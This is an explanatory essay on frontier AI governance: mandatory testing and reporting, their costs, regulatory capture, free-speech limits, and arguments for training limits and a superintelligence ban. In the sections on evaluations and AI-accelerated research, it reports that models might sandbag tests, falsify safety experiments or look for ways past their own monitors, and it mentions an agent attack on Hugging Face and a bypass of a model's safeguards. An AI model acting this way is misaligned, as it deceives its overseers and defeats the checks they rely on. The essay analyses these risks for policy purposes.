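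1. There is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity to govern it will take years.

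If all four are true, waiting for certainty means starting too late. Governments should therefore collect information, protect whistleblowers, hire experts and test models now, because these steps will help in almost any future. The word "radical" refers to the scale of the effort. They would have governments spend almost unlimited money and political capital on it, and they argue that a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure would be acceptable when so much is at stake.

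This last argument is too permissive by itself, since a 5% chance of helping could justify almost any expensive programme. Winter and Bullock limit it by ruling out measures that would seriously slow innovation. They also decline to recommend wider emergency powers, because a government could abuse them. Their remaining proposals are fairly moderate, but the budget is very large.

The strategy is attractive partly because people who disagree about AI can support it. Bullock (2026) says that someone who wants strict regulation should still prefer it to the status quo, and that companies may prefer it too, because a competent government can respond in a more targeted way if the public suddenly demands regulation. The strategy offers much less to anyone who rejects the first assumption. Winter and Bullock concede that most of their measures would become redundant if AI progress levels off.

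The strategy also leaves open when the government should stop preparing and act. One suggested tool is an if-then rule, which a legislature passes in advance but takes effect only after a specified event, such as a model reaching a certain capability. People still have to agree on the event and measure whether it has happened, which is another reason for evaluations.

### Evidence helps even if the danger is small

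A test that finds nothing alarming can still be useful. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. If careful tests showed that a model added very little, officials would have evidence for leaving it alone or relaxing existing rules.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, applied similar reasoning to AI that automates AI research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" such research through international coordination. The institute responded with 23 recommendations, chosen by five criteria. One criterion, set out in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, is that a policy should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared developments prove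 unlikely. Giving the government more visibility into automated research was one of the areas that met the criteria.

A government that lacks good evidence may also still restrict companies. Sexton describes the case of Anthropic's Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. Another company had found a way past the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in Fable 5's earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed to make the model safe.

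Sexton adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and received no such order. His source compares how well the two models write code, which is weak evidence that they were equally dangerous. But the rest of the story supports his argument that companies already face something close to a government veto, and that it is unpredictable. It also shows that running evaluations isn't enough, because the government made its decision without the people who had evaluated Fable 5. Sexton wants a law that makes the evaluation part of the decision and applies the same process to every developer.

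### Institutions take time to build

Winter and Bullock make four assumptions, and their argument depends most on the one about time. They argue that recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and drafting lawful powers takes years. If a government could set up a competent AI agency in a month, it could safely wait until it needed one.

Kolt and colleagues say that to use developers' reports, an agency would have to protect very sensitive information, understand it, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to do so impartially. They call this combination a new "muscle" for governments. Without it, a reporting requirement could do harm, because a badly protected government database of dangerous capabilities would be an obvious target for thieves.

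The US government has some of this capacity, but not much. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and says it should be at least $100 million a year, a figure that also appears in proposals from the America First Policy Institute and in a draft bill. Bullock notes that UK AISI gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's policy proposals, objects that they are presented as a list of duties even though some steps can't work until others are in place.

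California has roughly followed such a sequence. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on outside evaluators and auditors, in September 2026, and the recommendation to make independent testing mandatory came two months later. The order makes sense because a state that requires audits before it has standards for auditors may get many worthless audits. But evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio can create a conflict of interest.

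Britain's experience suggests that a determined government may need only a year or two to build technical skill, but that legal authority can take much longer. The British institute, founded in November 2023, took part in the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a year later. Three years on, it still depends on developers' consent.

### The cost to developers

Reporting is the least burdensome of the measures. Winter and Bullock write that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. They add that none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea during the public comment period, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes. Staff would have had to prepare the emails, but these companies already keep most of the information for their own use.

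Belfield makes the same point about assessing risk before a training run. Only a few companies can train frontier models, they do so once or twice a year, and they already plan these runs carefully, so sharing the assessment with a government would add little work. He expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what development costs. His argument depends on frontier training staying expensive enough that only large companies attempt it.

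Audits and government tests cost more than reports because outsiders need staff time, computing power and secure access. Even so, Sexton wants $100 million a year for CAISI, a tenth of the cost of a billion-dollar training run, and taxpayers would pay it. Opponents worry less about these costs than about delays and rules that large companies can bend in their favour.

### What a test is worth

A simple calculation shows when a test is worth having. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does society 100 units of harm, and withholding a safe one does 20, because people lose its benefits. Releasing a safe model or withholding a dangerous one does no harm. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

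If the developer releases the model untested, the expected loss is 10% of 100, or 10. Withholding it untested would be worse, because a 90% chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of 18.

Now suppose a test detects 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones, and the developer withholds any model that fails. The chance that a model is dangerous and passes is 2% (10% × 20%), for an expected loss of 2. The chance that a model is safe and fails is 9% (90% × 10%), for an expected loss of 1.8. The total is 3.8, which is 6.2 less than without the test, before counting the cost of running it.

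| Situation | Expected loss | Gain over releasing untested |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a test | 10 | 0 |
| Test detects 80% of dangerous models | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Test detects only 30% | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| Test detects 80%, but half the harm comes first | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Nobody can act on the result | 10 | 0 |

Most of the gain disappears if the test is weak. If it detects only 30% of dangerous models, the loss is 7 from those that slip through and still 1.8 from false alarms. A pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to about 8%, compared with about 2.4% for a pass on the stronger test. At this false-alarm rate, a test that detects less than 18% of dangerous models does more harm than good. The case for mandatory evaluations therefore depends heavily on how well real evaluations detect danger.

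Timing matters almost as much. Suppose half the harm from a dangerous model happens before the test, perhaps because the company's own agents have been using it for months or because someone has stolen the weights. The test comes too late to prevent that half, which is an expected loss of 5. Dangerous models that the test misses add 1 and false alarms add 1.8, for a total of 7.8.

The value of testing also depends on how likely a model is to be dangerous in the first place. If only 1% of models are dangerous, releasing them all untested has an expected loss of 1, while blocking every model flagged by the stronger test has an expected loss of about 2.2, because there are roughly 12 false alarms for every real one. A sensible official would then respond to an alarm by running a better test before blocking anything. So the claim that tests are useful whether the risk is high or low holds only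 if people use some judgement in responding to them.

If nobody can act on the result, the gain is zero and the cost of testing is wasted. Even without blocking the model, a developer could strengthen its safeguards, and software companies could fix their vulnerabilities before attackers get hold of a model that finds them. For this reason, Sexton's proposal would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. These steps could recover some of the 6.2 even where the government has no power to stop a release.

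## The case against new mandates

Many opponents of new mandates agree that governments know too little about frontier AI but doubt that legal duties to test and report are the right remedy. Their reasons differ, so a reply that answers one critic's objection may not address another's. The Trump administration fears that the United States would lose its lead over China. Some academics would prepare society for harm instead of restricting companies. Other critics want oversight but distrust the people who would run it.

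### Voluntary cooperation and China

In its June 2026 order, the Trump administration credits the United States' lead in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Even this voluntary order almost failed. In late May, President Trump called off the signing of a nearly identical draft after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, pressed him overnight to drop it. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" to the lead over China.

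Governments can set up voluntary cooperation quickly. Agencies finished the framework for the June order in two months. Illinois' audit duty begins almost 18 months after the governor signed the law, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Officials can also easily drop a voluntary programme if it turns out to be a mistake, and companies may be more candid when an honest answer can't lead to a fine.

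But a company can refuse to cooperate even if its model is too dangerous to release and nobody can make it safe in a reasonable time, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Not Regulation. Not Even Oversight. Trump's AI Order Won't Be Enough* points out.

Competition with China is also a better argument against delaying releases than against reporting. A company loses very little time to a Chinese competitor by sending officials test results it already has. Some Republicans seem to see room for a law of this kind. After Trump signed the order, Senator Ted Cruz said Congress must address catastrophic risk "without ceding ground to China or restricting Americans' free expression", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

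### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, predict in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly even when the technology improves fast. They accept that AI could still be dangerous, since attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations. But they want governments to respond mainly by building resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples include screening orders for synthetic biology products and helping hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws.

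One of their reasons for preferring this to restrictions on developers is that nobody can judge a system's risks well before people use it. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help catch the disease early. The comparison is limited because a dangerous-capability evaluation tests something narrower than whether a product will work in a hospital.

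Restrictions would also be hard to enforce. Nuclear controls work to some extent because a weapon needs enriched uranium, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, so controls on AI would have to keep getting stricter. Narayanan and Kapoor object on principle too. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude, and they think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

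They still make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, so they accept most of the modest measures. They wrote a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, while the June order was still a rumour. It treats an intervention as more "extraordinary" the more it rests on harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The table combines the two essays.

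| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor's view |
|---|---|
| Transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems | Support |
| Reporting of harmful incidents; protection for whistleblowers and researchers | Support |
| Early warning systems and more technical expertise in government | Support |
| Audits | Common ground with people who fear AI more |
| Voluntary government testing before release | A mild intervention that could give defenders time, if done well |
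| Licences to build or release powerful models | Oppose |
| Bans on open-weight models | Oppose |

A mandatory test without blocking power would fall between voluntary testing and a licence. It would be precautionary and would burden developers, but Congress could pass it in the normal way, so opponents of new mandates should, by their own criteria, find it easier to accept than a licence.

They disagree with supporters of mandates largely because they think AI's risks come mainly from deployment and much less from development. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents challenges this view because it involved no public release, although one could count internal use as deployment. If such incidents become common, hospitals and software companies will need to know what is happening inside AI companies in order to prepare, so even resilience will depend on government visibility.

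### Tests that are too new or soon out of date

Mandatory evaluations depend on people knowing how to do them. The Institute for Security and Technology says there are no agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and that even tests for cyberattack and weapons capabilities lack a common standard. According to CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, no public or private institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. Defining what a law covers is also difficult. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which "critical" incidents companies must report.

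Dean Ball, who once worked in the Trump White House, wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026) that officials who tried to write safety standards would probably make safety and security practices worse.

The best reply is that a law can require companies to test and disclose without prescribing the test. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ball also accepts disclosure laws, but he thinks independent experts need to check what companies claim. Within 24 hours of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused the company of violating SB 53, and no trusted body existed to settle the dispute. Ball has some stake in this solution, since he advises a nonprofit that works on verification and owns a small share of an AI insurance startup.

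A voluntary scheme would have the same problem, since it would use the same immature tests. But a mandate makes the problem more serious, because a company that passes a legally required test can cite the result as proof that it behaved responsibly, even if the test was poor.

Tests can become outdated just as legal definitions can, because questions that identify dangerous models this year may be too easy next year. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that the law should set rules and also create institutions that can generate them. One of her examples is a system for registering frontier models. Leicht, in *Send Them In*, proposes that outsiders oversee companies continuously instead of testing one finished model at a time.

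Both ideas give overseers more discretion. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a body that updates its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party before it, which will usually be a developer. Public consultation before each change would help prevent this but would slow the changes down. A legislature has to decide how much influence and how much delay to accept, because it can't avoid both.

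### What compliance costs

Critics also argue that mandates protect large companies from competition. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes audits as a fixed cost that large companies can easily afford but startups can't, and argues for product liability instead because it grows with what a product does. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* gives the hypothetical example of a startup of seven engineers that has to pay for the same compliance staff as Google.

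Current proposals mostly spare that startup. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends rules that apply to large developers rather than to particular models. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, takes a similar approach. It would require licensed outside assessors only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X. Other large developers would need an annual audit.

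Critics rarely put a number on the costs, and there is no well-established figure for what SB 53 or the EU Code costs a developer. As a rough comparison, Ball estimates that financial audit fees average less than 0.10% of a public company's revenue. He asked OpenAI's Codex to analyse financial filings and checked its answer against Google search results. At that rate, a developer just above Illinois' $500 million revenue threshold would pay under $500,000 a year. An AI audit may well cost more, because few people can do one and there are no standard methods. The estimate also leaves out the company's own staff time.

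An average can also hide the heavier burden on smaller companies that worries critics. Suppose an audit costs $2 million regardless of the company's size. That is 0.4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. The smaller company pays 40 times as much relative to its revenue, though 0.4% is unlikely to put it out of business.

Current state laws probably add little cost for the leading companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice. But a newcomer with different methods might have to reorganise its work to match its larger competitors.

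Delay may matter more than fees. Ball wrote that companies were releasing new models every three or four months, so a 30-day review would take up a quarter to a third of that time unless it overlapped with the company's own preparations. A shortage of assessors would make the wait longer. Amuse on X compares this to a city where only three firms can inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to study the assessor market every year, which would reveal a shortage without adding assessors.

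### Who pays the evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies slow down together and give evaluators such as METR desks in their offices. According to a Townhall column, Sacks called this a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the people who regulate them, and said METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The column adds that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have invested in Anthropic and also fund AI safety groups. These ties are a good reason for evaluators to disclose their funding, but the column gives no example of METR softening a finding.

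Companies also lobby against oversight. Musk and Zuckerberg, who pressed Trump to drop the draft order, both run companies that compete with Anthropic. So a company's support for a rule, or opposition to it, is weak evidence about the rule's merits.

People who want more regulation worry about capture too. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps industry interference and governments' complicity in it. A September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, warns of capture and "regulatory moats", rules that shield established companies from new competitors. It also notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, who co-wrote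 the paper, said separately that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

CDT's warning is about how to design oversight, not whether to regulate. In its *CA AI Working Group Draft Report Comments* (2025), CDT praised California's working group on frontier models and said that it promotes "effective regulation and governance of AI systems".

The best evidence for the capture argument comes from finance. Before the 2008 crash, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their packages of loans. If an employee at one agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor, as Scholl explains in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government had certified these agencies, and some current proposals would have it license AI auditors in much the same way.

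Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded mostly by industry and modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerages. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* objects to this model, noting that FINRA received $958.8 million in regulatory revenue from its member firms in 2024. A law professor read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had punished 18 investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. He concluded that self-regulation of investment bankers had failed.

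One solution is for a public agency to assign auditors to developers and pay them from a fee on all large developers, so that an auditor wouldn't lose business by failing a model. Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Insurance works less well for the worst disasters, where the damage could far exceed what the insurer could pay. Neither solution creates more experts. Most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for a developer or for a group with the same funders, and a government agency would have to hire from the same small field.

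### Secrecy, leaks and a regime worse than none

Some critics think the June order is worse than no testing regime at all. According to Mowshowitz, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for warnings about very rapid AI progress, agreed on this when the order looked dead. Ball thinks the order prepares the way for licensing. He also objects to the classified threshold, because most researchers lack security clearances and so might not know whether the order covers the model they are training. And he doubts that intelligence agencies can do much in 30 days to make a model safer. Still, he called the order a "small-medium" mistake.

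Neil Chilson, another critic of heavy regulation, welcomed the order's rejection of licensing but pointed out that the order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. Officials could use that uncertainty to help one company and delay another. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the political left and describes the framework as voluntary "in name only".

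The choice of the NSA adds to the concern. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that this intelligence agency will help decide which organisations get early access to the most capable models, with no duty to give Congress even an unclassified summary. The agency also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Homeland Security News Wire writes that American agencies will presumably consider using the models against adversaries and would be "silly not to".

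Congress could fix many of these faults with a better law that publishes the criteria, sets deadlines, requires reports and restricts what agencies may do with a model. Having no regime also leaves officials free to act arbitrarily, as they arguably did when they suspended Fable 5. Ball himself, with Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, has called on Congress to require audits by independent expert bodies under government oversight, in an article that The Dossier quotes and criticizes. But legal limits on an intelligence agency are hard to enforce when most of its work is secret, which is a reason to give the testing to a civilian body where possible.

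Testing can also leak secrets in both directions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that developers want to protect their systems while evaluators want to protect their test questions, which lose their value if a developer can train on them. One possible answer is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which a test can run without either side seeing the other's secrets. MINT Research describes an attempt at this with Google DeepMind. But an enclave doesn't help an evaluator who needs to interview staff or read internal messages, and it can't stop someone from leaking the written findings.

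### Free speech

A law that makes a company publish its assessment of a risk compels it to speak, which the US Constitution restricts. Courts are usually more willing to let governments require companies to state plain facts than opinions. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let a state require advertisers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech.

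A report that someone stole a model's weights is clearly a statement of fact. A company's view on whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe is closer to an opinion, and it is hard to predict how a court would treat it. Lawmakers could lower the legal risk by asking for test results and incident reports, and by letting companies send speculative assessments to officials in confidence. But the public would then see less, which would weaken one of the main reasons for disclosure.

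Rules that delay a release raise a separate problem, because software can count as speech. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount. A compulsory waiting period would temporarily stop developers from publishing a model, which a duty to test it would not. Developers of open-weight models would have the best grounds to challenge a waiting period because they publish the model itself.

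## The case that testing and reporting are not enough

Other critics think that testing and reporting would do too little. They expect a government that relies on these measures to learn about a dangerous model too late, or to learn in time but lack the power to act. Much of this argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley whose staff have also studied how governments could halt AI development. Researchers with less drastic aims accept parts of the argument.

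### Five premises

1. Tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so failing a task doesn't prove that a model can't do it, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024).
2. A model can be dangerous before release. Barnett and Thiergart argue that training a powerful misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, or using it internally could itself lead to a loss of control.
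3. Information does nothing unless someone acts on it. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, write that governments must be able to respond to emerging risks as well as know about them, which might require new legal powers.
4. Fast progress leaves less time to decide. Clymer and colleagues use the term "adaptation lag" for safety measures and government falling behind what AI can do.
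5. Governments can't undo some developments. Barnett makes this case in *The Closing Window*.

On this view, a government that requires only testing and reporting, and postpones stronger measures, may be unable to prevent a catastrophe.

The conclusion needs only two of the five premises and any one of the other three. The first is that someone must act, because otherwise the reports would be enough by themselves. The second is that some things are irreversible, because a government that could undo its mistakes could learn from them. The other three are weak tests, danger before release and fast progress, each of which is a separate reason why action might come too late. For example, a model could do its damage during training even if the tests at release were perfect, and tests could miss the danger even if progress were slow.

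Suppose each of these three problems has a 30% chance of making a government act too late. If they are independent, the chance that at least one will is about 66%. But they are probably correlated, because fast progress also makes testing harder and internal use riskier, and this would lower the figure, though not below 30%. If a government could recover from half of such delays, the chance of permanent failure would halve. So an opponent of this argument gains more by showing that governments can recover from delay than by showing that tests are better than critics think.

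The argument also assumes that developers won't reliably act on bad test results on their own. If they always withheld dangerous models, a government might never need the power to force them to do so.

### What a test can establish

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations can, in principle, assess whether people could misuse a model, because the evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at finding its dangerous abilities. Developers can help by giving evaluators a version without safety training and letting them train it further, which ordinary users can't do. But this advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights. Even with the advantage, evaluators may not match a government with secret expertise.

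Ruling out harm from a model that acts by itself is much harder. Evaluators would have to find nearly everything the model can do, including methods that no person has thought of. The model might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test. Extra training can sometimes bring out a hidden ability, but only if people have examples of it to train on, and nobody has examples of a kind of cyberattack that humans haven't discovered.

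Even without sandbagging, evaluators can badly underestimate a model. On the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited only 5% of the instances of a common software flaw. When researchers on Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart expect that newer models may need less help of this kind because developers train them to work as agents, but they call this prediction very uncertain.

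Developers also use tests to decide whether it is safe to build the next model. They look for precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones, and stop if they find any. This fails if the dangerous ability appears sooner after the weaker one than expected, or at the same time. A company that tests after every large increase in training could then go from a safe model to a dangerous one between two tests.

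To deal with these problems, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that any developer using evaluations to argue that its model is safe should have to publish and justify the assumptions behind them, and that outside experts should review the justifications. Evaluations of an existing model rest on three main assumptions: that evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test task would also fail at the real one, and that evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. Predicting what future models will do requires seven more, such as that evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable.

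The proposal is much stronger than a disclosure rule, because regulation could require developers to stop if tests reveal unacceptable danger or if they can't justify their assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart think several of these assumptions can't currently be justified for autonomous AI. A regulator who applied the rule strictly to high-risk systems might therefore have to halt much of frontier development, even if no test had shown that a model was dangerous. A weaker version that only required developers to publish their assumptions could fit into a law such as California's.

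### When AI speeds up its own development

Researchers outside MIRI are also concerned about danger before release. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* has authors from Redwood Research in the United States and from Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua University in China. Its proposals came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

Clymer and colleagues define two thresholds, and a company reaches the lower one when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research and development more than laying off half its engineers and researchers would. At that point, they argue, developers should still understand the details that matter for their models' safety and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power. Otherwise, an agent might falsify a safety experiment or use research computers to look for ways past its own monitors.

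AI crosses the higher threshold when it can improve rapidly (within a year, for example), with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power used to train frontier models, to the point of disrupting key government institutions or killing tens of millions of people. Before then, developers should have strong enough security to stop people or AI systems from stealing their software, and should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from internal models. Clymer and colleagues are very unsure whether such rapid improvement will happen, but they recommend starting now because, they say, most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

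This supports giving the government more visibility, but it is also evidence that visibility has limits. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing internal models continuously and interviewing technical staff. They mention new powers to intervene only once, in a tentative sentence. Someone who accepts their account of the danger could reasonably want much more than they propose, because a report does little good if the government needs six months to respond and the next dangerous model arrives in three.

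Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had argued that transparency laws should come first because they would produce evidence for stricter rules later. But he had also estimated that powerful AI was one or two years away, which Transformer considers too little time for transparency laws to supply the evidence for stricter ones. Amodei has since called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models.

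### Barnett's *The Closing Window*

Barnett asks whether governments would still be able to restrain AI if they decided to in the future. He is mainly concerned with "catastrophically dangerous" models, which he defines to include those that could cause a catastrophe directly, those that could substantially help build such a model, and those that someone could modify to do either.

He argues that a government would find it much easier to restrain the training of these models than their use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running the finished model may take only a few. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, so officials could plausibly find and monitor every site large enough for training. To control how people used the model, they would have to monitor a far larger number of small sites.

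Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also creates many copies on different chips and saves checkpoints. Even a government that destroyed every copy might fail to convince its rivals that it had.

Barnett lists 15 pathways by which governments could lose the option to restrain AI. He calls only five of them almost impossible to reverse.

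| Barnett's rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI methods, or better results from running models for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of autonomous models |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed restrictions on research; public dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China |
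| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; countries refusing international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and the pathways affect one another. He identifies eight other pathways that could lead directly to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model, including some he considers reversible. For example, countries that refused inspections for a few years could later change their minds, but someone might have trained a dangerous model in the meantime.

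Algorithmic progress weakens any limit on training because it reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 per year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, a run of the same length could reach the same ability with about 400 chips after five years at the slow rate, or about 28 after two years at the fast rate. Barnett therefore expects that restraining AI for more than a few months would also require restrictions on research. Governments might have to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work, which would be far more intrusive than watching data centres.

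The argument that a dangerous model cannot be undone is strongest once someone has published its weights, and weaker while the model exists only inside one company. Proving to China that an American company has deleted a model may be impossible, but the US government could guard the servers and stop the company from using it. Barnett acknowledges that his measures matter less to governments willing to accept lower assurance, and therefore lower safety.

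Barnett's broad definition also makes it hard to say whether the window is still open. He treats existing models as safe enough to keep using under his plan. But companies already use models to write code and help with AI research, so whether the window is open depends on how much help counts as "substantial". Barnett thinks nobody knows where the points of no return are, and recommends acting early for that reason. That is sensible for cheap measures such as tracking chips, but the argument is too broad to support expensive ones, because an unknown deadline could justify almost any restriction at almost any time.

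### Limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind of agreement that Barnett, a co-author, wants governments to be able to make. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms humans across most intellectual tasks. Countries would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips, verify how people use them, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. In Barnett's version, people could keep using existing models.

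Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if countries had implemented it when the paper was written, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also concede that the political will doesn't exist, and that under the agreement the US would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear costs.

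The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario of very rapid AI progress, has a similar plan, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It also calls for more transparency from AI companies and for spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would verify that it did. If the deal collapsed, countries would destroy the computing power added since the deal began, perhaps with kill switches that their rivals controlled.

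*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about the plan, estimates that verification would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. It also estimates that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and argues that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. Barnett worries more about the remainder, because a small share of a very large total may still be enough for a dangerous training run. Both could be right, since a secret project might stay years behind the leaders and still build something catastrophic.

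### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same threshold as the EU's AI Act. The department's head would adjust the threshold each year.

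After the pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

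In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office quotes promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their models become too dangerous, and claims that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep them. That claim is less true now than when the office published it in early September. Anthropic said in November that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is a real step, though much smaller than the bill would require.

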